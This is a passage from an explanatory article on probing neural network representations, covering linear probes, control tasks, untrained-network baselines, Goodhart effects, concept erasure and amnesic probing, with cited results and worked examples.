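Ritchie and colleagues look to behaviour for better evidence. In one experiment, researchers could decode the category of a shape from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital complex, but decoding worked better on the trials participants got right only in the later area. Ritchie and colleagues consider even this weak evidence, because badly formatted information in one area can correlate with behaviour that depends on another. They prefer to test whether the arrangement of activity patterns, interpreted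 through a psychological model, predicts behaviour. Two studies found that people responded faster when the activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard model of decision-making predicts. Ritchie and colleagues regard such results as promising, but not as proof of what the brain represents.

### Linear probes in artificial networks

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrated why usable information matters by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone recognize the lion in time to escape.

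Alain and Bengio based their argument for linear probes on the last layer of an image classifier, which computes a linear score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Training therefore pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable in that layer's input. To see what happens earlier, they trained linear probes at 16 successive points in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error fell from 94% at the first point to 31% at the last, and rose only once, from 76% to 77%. The training objective did not directly require the classes to become steadily more separable through the middle layers, and they found the regularity surprising.

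Some of the improvement may come from how they set up the probes. They reduced each channel of a layer to a single number, so the probes received 256 numbers at the first point and 2,048 at the last. Separability can also improve without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

Linear probes also have a practical advantage. Fitting one with cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a poor local solution, as it can with a neural network.

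### What the next layer can compute

The argument from the last layer doesn't directly apply to the middle of a network, but each unit in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations. If a linear readout can extract Y, a single unit can get Y from that sum, without any earlier computation.

The difficulty is that the network doesn't stop at the weighted sum. Each unit then applies a non-linear function, and the layer after that combines the results. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, a log-linear readout gets 0 bits about Y = a XOR b from the pair (a, b). Two ReLU units and a sum are enough to compute it:

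Y = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

If only one coin is 1, this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and if both are 1, it gives 2 − 2 = 0. A layer that receives (a, b) can therefore make Y available to the next layer. Over many layers, a network can use information in much more complicated forms. The linear probe at the first point in ResNet-50 was wrong 94% of the time, but the activations there held everything the remaining layers needed to classify most images correctly. Linear readability measures the information available to a unit in one step, which can be far less than the rest of the network can use.

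Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to explain the success of linear methods by the architecture of transformers. They point to two linear maps that information passes through. One is the part of an attention head that carries information from one token's vector to another's. The other is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They call a feature communicable if it has the same value in several contexts and a linear readout of one of these maps recovers the value. Their theorem states that the information about a communicable feature lies in the same subspace in every context.

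The proof combines the linear map and the linear readout into a single vector w, such that w · h(c) gives the feature's value in every context c, where h(c) is the network's state. If two contexts have the same value, their states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. But the definition of "communicable" already includes linear readability, so the theorem can't explain why a feature is linearly readable. A network could also send (a, b) through a linear map and compute a XOR b afterwards.

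In the accompanying experiment, Saurez and colleagues took a two-layer transformer with a small non-linear network in place of its linear output layer and trained it to divide numbers modulo 97. The non-linear output was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same hidden states was only about 20% accurate, where chance is about 1%. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in circles, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. A network can therefore give correct answers from states in which those answers aren't linearly readable. With an ordinary linear output layer, this could still happen in earlier states but not in the final ones.

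Saurez and colleagues also found that many features have a consistent direction in practice. In Llama-3-8B, they compared the activations for country names such as "France" with those for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of attention heads, names were more similar to descriptions of the same country than to descriptions of others. These are favourable cases, because each class has its own name. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features may behave differently if they determine which tokens attend to each other, since that step isn't linear.

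### Matching the probe to its reader

If linear probes are justified because the network itself reads its representations linearly, then a component that reads them nonlinearly calls for a different probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same structure as the component whose access to information it measures. The readout family V is then the set of functions the component could compute with some choice of weights. This gives the linear probe that Alain and Bengio recommend when the component is a linear output layer, and mutual information when the component can compute any function.

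They applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words. A head gives each pair of words i and j a score and converts the scores into weights:

α_ij = (K r_i) · (Q r_j),

w_ij = exp(α_ij) / Σ_j′ exp(α_ij′).

Here r_i is the vector for word i, and K and Q are learned matrices. The score multiplies two linear functions, so the head can respond to products that a linear readout can't compute.

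The experiment tested whether a new attention head, trained as a probe, could recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word that governs it. The head was trained so that its weights indicated these links. The probability of a tree was the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over every possible tree. There are too many trees to list, but a theorem about graphs gives the sum quickly.

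An English sentence in the data had about 31.2 bits of information about its tree, as estimated with a deep neural network. The table shows how much of that information the probe extracted from the best layer of each of three language models.

| Model | Layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

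The probe could not extract most of the syntactic information from an untrained network with BERT's architecture. Its score therefore distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, unlike mutual information. The trends were similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

Even a small mismatch between probe and component affected the result. Pimentel and colleagues also tried a probe in which K and Q were the same matrix, as in some earlier work on syntax, so a link between two words had the same score in both directions. In English, this probe extracted at most 23 bits, 5 fewer than the full attention head.

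Pimentel and colleagues then examined BERT's existing heads. None produced weights that strongly resembled a syntax tree, although several heads might each use part of one. The 28 bits are therefore an estimate of what a head could extract with suitable weights. The researchers leave open what BERT's heads actually use.

The principle is a better reason for choosing V than habit, but someone still has to choose the component. A single unit starts with a linear readout, and an attention head compares pairs of words. A whole layer can do both, and all the remaining layers together can compute much more.

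### Features that need more than one direction

Many researchers justify linear probes by citing the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues (2022) state a well-known version, that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It distinguishes a strong version, in which all features that networks use are directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

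A feature can be linearly readable without being a single direction, because a linear readout can combine several directions. Days of the week are the standard example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also presents evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations for calendar arithmetic, such as finding which day comes a given number of days after another.

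Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle. Number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at angle θ_k = 2πk/7. A linear readout of the coordinates (x, y) can identify every day by giving day k the score

x cos θ_k + y sin θ_k,

which is highest for the correct day. But along any single direction the days go up and then come down again, so their order around the week is lost. If the readout has to predict the day's number instead, the best linear fit explains only 66% of the variance. It predicts 2.0 for Monday, 0.8 for Tuesday and 4.0 for Sunday. Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale.

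Adding days is harder. If a representation has one circle for the starting day, at angle α, and another for the number of days to add, at angle β, the position of the answer depends on

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The formula for the sum of the two days contains products of coordinates from their circles, and a log-linear readout of the circles gets 0 bits about the sum if all combinations of days are equally likely. The coin example is the same problem with a two-day week, since XOR is addition modulo 2. A linear readout can recover each day from two dimensions, but it can't recover their sum until the network computes it.

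*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B with 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Uncertainty is a useful test because a ring has no separate place for hesitation between Monday and Wednesday, since the point halfway between them is Tuesday. A state that could also move towards the centre would not have this problem. Both arrangements need more than one dimension, and a linear readout could identify a clearly stated day in either.

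Lee and colleagues list several other shapes as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. They include spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and features that depend on closeness to a central point. These shapes don't necessarily prevent a linear readout. If a spiral climbs like a staircase, its height gives the size of the number. Finding the nearest of several central points is also a linear problem, because

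‖r − c‖² = ‖r‖² − 2c · r + ‖c‖²,

and ‖r‖² is the same for every centre c. Deciding whether r lies within a certain distance of one centre is generally not linear.

### Features that a linear readout misses

Magnitude can carry information that a linear readout can't fully extract. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and has to store what it needs in a single state. As Lee and colleagues report, Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that GRUs, a type of recurrent network, represent each token's position in concentric layers.

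A much simpler code shows the problem. Suppose a state stores two bits, a and b, along the same direction, with a at twice the size of b:

h = 2a + b.

The four combinations give h the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so h determines both bits. A linear readout can extract a by checking whether h is above 1.5. But as h rises, b goes 0, 1, 0, 1, so no single threshold separates its zeros from its ones, and the best threshold is right three times out of four. To do better, a reader can work out a first and subtract 2a from h to get b, like peeling off the outer layer of the onion. This state has only one dimension, so the problem isn't a lack of directions.

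A linear probe sometimes fails because the experimenter probed for the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues describe a GPT model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished white pieces from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, and reached 99%. A piece's colour is the XOR of whether the current player owns it and whose turn it is, so a linear readout may extract both of those and still fail to extract the colour.

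The network did have a linear representation of the board, and researchers had missed it. But whenever a linear probe fails, a supporter can defend the hypothesis the same way, by saying that the experimenter chose the wrong feature, even when nobody has found a better one.

Relations between facts provide evidence of a different kind. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work the survey also covers, tried to predict a language model's representation of an answer from its representation of the subject, using a linear map:

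h_object = W h_subject + b.

A linear map tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals. It tended to fail for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier research had found that models can learn both kinds of relation well, so a model may still be able to supply the answer where a linear map fails.

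### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, is hard to refute. Its supporters can dismiss any counterexample as not one of those features. Showing that one feature is linear is also weak evidence that others are, or that the same feature is linear on different data. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies solved by adding and subtracting vectors, but less than 30% on a larger one.

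They propose that each claim should name a model, a location in it, a feature f and a distribution of inputs. It should also specify a loss function ℓ, which measures the readout's errors, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

E[ℓ(W r(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ ε,

where r(x) is the representation of input x. If ℓ is the surprise in bits, this sets a maximum for the conditional V-entropy when V contains the log-linear readouts. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that the network uses the feature as separate, because testing it requires an intervention.

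Their survey does not explain why linear structure would be strongest in the middle layers of a language model. The main mathematical explanations apply only to the last layer, where a linear map produces the scores for the next token, but experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. In a study of six properties, including truthfulness and sycophancy, linear probes worked best at layer 15 of 28. One possible reason is that the last layer has to predict the next token, which may not require keeping such properties separable. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the probes predicted the same classes as the network itself, and they improved all the way to the last layer. The linear maps in attention heads that Saurez and colleagues describe occur throughout a transformer, so they could help explain why the middle layers have linear structure, but not why it would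 be strongest there.

Dozens of the papers in the survey cite the hypothesis as a reason for using linear methods, often based on results from other layers or features. Experimenters can avoid relying on the hypothesis by also training a non-linear probe, as the researchers who recorded from IT neurons did. If the non-linear probe does no better, there is little sign that the linear one has missed anything. If it does much better, there is more to extract, but the experimenter then has to ask how much of the improvement comes from the probe's own computation.

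## When does a readout's score mislead?

A non-linear probe that beats a linear one may have extracted information that the linear probe could not, or it may be better at memorising. A score can also understate what a representation contains, when the probe fails to extract something that another readout could. Both errors become more likely when researchers choose a probe, layer or network because of its score.

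### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

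A researcher who trains one probe, sees a held-out score of 97% and concludes that the network understands grammar has confused a measure with the thing it is supposed to indicate. Goodhart's law applies only when someone selects readouts or representations by their held-out scores, and here the score played no part in choosing the probe or the network.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart effect and don't discuss probes, so applying their types here is a matter of interpretation. The regressional type fits best. It arises when the measure M is the goal G plus random error,

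M = G + ε,

because anyone who selects for a high M also selects for a high ε. Suppose an experimenter trains 25 probes to answer a balanced yes-or-no question about which the representation holds no information. Each probe has a true accuracy of 50%, and on 400 test examples its score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 25 scores will average about 55%, and the winning probe will fall back to 50% on new examples. Experimenters avoid this by choosing probes on validation data and scoring them on separate test data, but the protection disappears if they look at the test scores and choose again.

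The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type doesn't resemble what the original law was about. That objection concerns only the name, since the 5 points of inflation are the same if one calls them selection bias. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the amount of harm depends on the distribution of the error. If very large errors are common enough, optimising the measure can make the goal worse, not just fail to improve it.

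In the extremal type, selection pushes the measure into conditions where its relationship to the goal no longer holds. This fits networks that engineers trained to make a probe fail. The adversarial type requires another agent with its own goals, such as a developer who wants a model to pass an audit that relies on probes. Neither a probe nor the network under study is normally such an agent.

### When the probe learns the task

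A probe can get a high score even from vectors that only identify words. Given enough examples, it can learn that "the" is a determiner and "dog" a noun, and it will do well on new sentences because most words recur with their usual tag. The network has then contributed little beyond distinguishing the words.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily a probe can memorise tags. They introduced the control task that Voita and Titov later used, in which each word has a fixed random tag. The network can't have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

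They also studied dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that governs each word in a sentence. In the control task for dependency edges, each vocabulary word always points to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The table gives percentages for the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo, using probes with default settings. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their coordinates together with learned weights.

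| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edge | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edge | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edge | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

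For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so the extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising. For dependency edges, hidden layers improved the real score by 3.3 and 4.9 points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax.

Most of these probes were much larger than they needed to be. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left part-of-speech accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity, and in probes with two hidden layers it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

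The probes also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. If so, some of the distinctions it drew came from the probe and not from ELMo.

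*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) tested for memorisation by comparing a probe's performance on words from its training data with its performance on other words. In a network that translates Czech into English, the effect was larger for a probe with a hidden layer than for a linear probe. It disappeared only for a linear probe that used context-sensitive vectors and the largest training set.

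Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal probe only needs to memorise each word's tag. A probe's ability to memorise words may tell us little about its ability to learn a rule that depends on context.

Control accuracy also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of training a classifier on its vectors. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Ranked by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests contradicted that ranking. Any representation that makes words easy to identify will help a probe with the control task, because the random tags are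 assigned by word. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation.

An experimenter also has to guess which shortcut to control for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so only position can predict the label. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A control that randomised labels word by word would not have tested for this shortcut.

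### What an untrained network scores

Another common check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM was only 3 points behind the best trained one on parts of speech. It was 8 points behind on supertags, a set of 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

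With 1% of the labels, the untrained LSTM dropped below every trained network, and even below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on part-of-speech tagging and 9 on supertagging. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough data, probes on the untrained network were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a single state. The untrained network did better than all the trained ones, because its random weights had kept the words easy to identify, though without arranging them by grammar.

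Hewitt and Liang ran a similar comparison with ELMo's two context-sensitive layers and an untrained network that receives ELMo's word embeddings. The table gives their part-of-speech results.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: accuracy | Hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
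| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The hidden-layer probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's layer 2 than on an untrained baseline. But it was also worse at memorising random tags from layer 2, so it presumably relied less on the identity of the word and more on something that ELMo had learned. By the same reasoning, layer 2 ranks above layer 1, because it has higher selectivity despite its lower accuracy.

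One untrained network is a single draw from many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using a whole set of them as a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found apparent responses. The proposed test re-randomises the network B times, trains a probe each time and calculates

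p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With B = 100, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already linearly available in the word embeddings. The sentiment result is weak evidence that training made no difference, because BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and might have been significant with a larger sample.

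*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), by contrast, reports that untrained models did better than guessing the most common label but far worse than trained models. Scrambling the input changed the scores of probes on untrained models by less than 1 point, as one would expect if those probes relied on the identity of single words.

The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features. Researchers often ask a language model to describe each feature, then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. In Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained and randomised networks, so a feature can be easy to describe even if training didn't produce it.

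### Changing the labels or changing the vectors

A control task replaces the labels, while the control function of Pimentel and colleagues replaces the representation with only part of it, such as the identity of the word. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the two approaches are nearly equivalent if one measures both in cross-entropy.

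Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the earlier formula for a probe's cross-entropy, which then becomes

H_q(Y | R) = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + D.

A low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a small D. Pimentel and colleagues had called Hewitt and Liang's distinction a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz identify a small D with "the probe learned the task" and conclude that the distinction was valid. Both groups accept the same equation, so this part of the dispute is about wording.

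Now let C be a control label that is independent of the representation and has the same overall frequencies as Y. The probe's cross-entropy on C is H(Y) + D_C, where D_C is its divergence on the control task. Subtracting gives

H_q(C | R) − H_q(Y | R) = I(Y; R) + D_C − D.

For a control function c, the corresponding difference is

H_q(Y | c(R)) − H_q(Y | R) = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)) + D_c − D,

where D_c is the divergence of the probe that reads c(R). If c makes the vectors random, I(Y; c(R)) is zero and both differences estimate I(Y; R). Each has an error equal to the difference between two divergences, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true probabilities.

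The argument requires the control label to be independent of the representation, and Hewitt and Liang's labels are not. If they were, no probe could do better than guessing on new examples, but the linear probe was right 71.2% of the time. Each random tag is a fixed function of the word, and the vector identifies the word. With H(C | R) = 0, the difference becomes

H_q(C | R) − H_q(Y | R) = D_C − D − H(Y | R).

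For a given representation, the last term is the same for every probe. The rest compares how close the probe comes to the best possible predictions on the random tags and on the real ones. In this form, selectivity reflects what the probe learns easily, which is how Hewitt and Liang use it. It doesn't estimate mutual information.

Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe the agreement as high because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gives correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are low in absolute terms, and an experimenter who switched criteria would often prefer a different probe.

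### When a useful representation scores below its baseline

Subtracting a baseline can make a useful representation look worthless. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives the example of a sentence that contains "record" both as a noun and as a verb. A baseline probe that sees each word without its context gives both occurrences the same tag and gets 75% of the sentence right. A second representation stores a word's part of speech only when it isn't the usual one for that word, and is a vector of zeros otherwise. A probe on this representation scores 25%, 50 points below the baseline.

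The representation nevertheless contains exactly what the baseline lacks. A probe that receives both gets everything right, 25 points more than the baseline alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this comparison into a general method. One probe receives the baseline B joined to the representation R, the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros, and the difference between their scores estimates conditional V-information:

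I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

An artificial language with two equally common words shows the amounts in bits. One word is a noun 90% of the time and a verb otherwise, while the other is a verb 90% of the time and a noun otherwise. The tag has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the word lowers this to 0.47 bits, so the baseline provides 0.53 bits. Let R hold +1 for an unexpected noun, −1 for an unexpected verb and 0 otherwise. R determines the tag 10% of the time and leaves noun and verb equally likely the rest of the time, so alone it provides only 0.10 bits. The ordinary comparison gives 0.10 − 0.53 = −0.43 bits.

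Given both the word and R, a log-linear readout can give the word a moderate weight and R a larger one, so that R outweighs the word whenever R isn't zero. The remaining uncertainty approaches zero, and the conditional V-information is 0.47 bits.

The answer still depends on the readout family. If R flagged that a tag was unexpected without giving the tag, a readout would have to reverse its prediction from the word whenever the flag appeared. This is the XOR problem again, so a log-linear readout would gain 0 bits from the flag even with the word available.

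Hewitt and colleagues used the method to compare ELMo's layers after taking account of its word embeddings. The values are in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, ordinary | Layer 2, ordinary | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
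| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning halves the advantage of layer 1, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that part of layer 1's higher accuracy came from the word's identity. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers above its word embeddings, conditional probing shows that the part-of-speech information already present in the word embeddings fades in the later layers, while the part that depends on context remains accessible much deeper into the network. The ordinary comparison does not separate the two, so part-of-speech information as a whole seems to fade.

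### Low scores

A probe can score near chance because its readout family is too narrow or because it had too few examples. Trying a more flexible probe sometimes shows which. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a language model's activations from before it produced an answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, with the answer taken as the majority of five attempts, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76, so the linear probe's score alone would have led to an underestimate of what the activations held.

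Flexible probes don't always help. In the same study, they offered little or no improvement under standard decoding, and when predicting the success rate, they deteriorated more than linear probes did at high reasoning. A neural network can closely approximate a linear readout, so they probably did worse because the larger probe was hard to train on the available data.

Low scores are least trustworthy when the network was trained to produce them. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained tweet-classifying networks against an adversary that tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. The adversary's accuracy on held-out data fell to chance. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the network and trained a new classifier on its vectors, the new classifier predicted the attributes substantially better than chance, across several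 tasks and datasets. Xu and colleagues got a similar result in their fairness experiments when they changed the readout family.

Optimising a network against a fixed readout can lower that readout's score without removing the information. This resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal type of Goodhart effect. For networks not trained against a probe, a score near chance is some evidence that simple readouts can't extract the attribute. Training against the probe favours any network that gives a low score, including one that has only moved the attribute to where the probe can't detect it. Their adversarial type doesn't fit, despite the name "adversarial training", because the network has no goals of its own that conflict with the experimenter's.

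### What linear erasure guarantees

Concept erasure means changing a representation so that a given class of readouts can no longer predict a chosen quantity. For linear readouts, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) give an exact solution in *LEACE*. They prove that no linear readout can beat one that ignores the representation if, and only if, every class has the same average vector:

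E[R | Y = y] = E[R] for every y.

The reason is convexity, which is also why log-linear readouts of two coin tosses failed. Within each class, a linear readout's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. If all classes have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so the readout can't do better than one that always returns that score. The proof works for cross-entropy, squared error and any other convex loss. An adversary's failure can't guarantee that the result holds for all of these losses.

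LEACE reaches this condition with the linear map and shift that change the vectors least, in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no label, let μ be the average vector, Σ the covariance matrix of the representation and σ its covariance with the label. If Σ has an inverse, the edited vector is

r′ = r − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ].

Consider the coin representation (a, b, ab), which gives a log-linear reader the full bit about Y = a XOR b. The average vector is (½, ½, ½) when Y = 0 and (½, ½, 0) when Y = 1. LEACE leaves a and b alone and replaces ab with

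(a + b)/2 − ¼,

the best linear estimate of ab from the other two coordinates. Both averages are now (½, ½, ¼). The mean squared change is a third of what it would be if every ab were replaced by its average value.

The V-information for log-linear readouts has fallen from 1 bit to 0. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because a and b still determine Y, and a network with two ReLU units can recover Y perfectly. The next layer of the original network could also recover Y, and a linear probe would then succeed again. Erasing a concept from one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be absent from later ones.

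Even a linear rule can beat chance if it is scored by accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. Predicting Y = 1 whenever a + b is above ½ is right in three of the four cases, although no log-linear readout of the edited vectors has a cross-entropy below 1 bit.

Recovery is usually less complete than with XOR. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed along some direction, both with mean zero but with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Linear erasure has nothing to remove because the means are equal. But a readout that uses only the distance from zero, and assigns values beyond about 1.57 to the wider class, is right 74% of the time. A hospital that applied linear erasure to its vectors would protect diagnoses from linear readouts trained with a convex loss, but not from an attacker who used this rule.

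### What to declare with a score

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers publish their uncertainty, the alternatives they tested and the scope of their claim. For a probing score, readers need at least the following:

- The readout family and how the experimenter trained it. "A neural probe" is too vague, since shrinking a hidden layer to 10 units can more than triple selectivity while accuracy hardly moves.
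- The data, including the number of labelled examples and any other difference between the classes.
- The baseline, whether it is a guess of the commonest label, the word alone, random labels or untrained networks, with the uncertainty in the baseline as well as in the score.
- The selection procedure, which covers every layer, probe and network that the experimenter tried, and the data used to choose among them.

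Research on benchmark contamination shows what can go wrong without these details. To find out whether a language model saw a test's questions during training, some researchers have trained probes to separate texts that it probably saw from texts that it didn't. If the unseen texts are more recent, the two sets also differ in topic and style, and a classifier that doesn't use the model at all can often tell them apart. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, reports that one such probe had an AUC of 69.8% on sets divided by date. On deliberately contaminated models, where both sets came from the same dataset, its AUC was 54.0% and 51.9%. Braun also criticises the probe's developers for choosing the layer on validation data without correcting for that selection.

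Braun's own method subtracts a baseline estimated from comparable sets of texts, and in one test it gave a p-value of 0.0075. But this p-value left out the variation in the baseline, whose standard deviation across random splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance distribution he was testing against. When he included this variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and he withdrew his claim to have found anything.

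Clear reporting of evaluation methods also helps readers judge which differences in score are too small to matter. Hewitt and Liang state that they measured accuracy on the development set and stopped training each probe when its loss on that set no longer improved. Using the same set for both is unlikely to explain a gap of 21.6 points on the control task, but it is a good reason not to rank two probes that differ by 0.1.

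## Does it settle the matter if the network uses the information?

A probing score measures what an experimenter can extract from a network, which the network itself may never use. Many researchers would rather ask whether it does. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define representation so that part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can sometimes be in error about the property.

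Adopting this definition is a choice about how to use words, but we still need evidence to tell whether a particular network uses a piece of information. Researchers usually test this by changing the network's internal state and checking what happens to the output. But these tests have turned out to depend on a choice of readouts too.

### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed that probes can learn to predict a property that never varied in a network's training data and so couldn't help with its task. This can happen because a network that gives different inputs different states will carry a great deal of information that its task doesn't need.

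In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from BERT's vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors, then removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until one was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words. If BERT needs the property at that point, its predictions should get worse.

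Removing any part of a vector can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because the words were visible in the input. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
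|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
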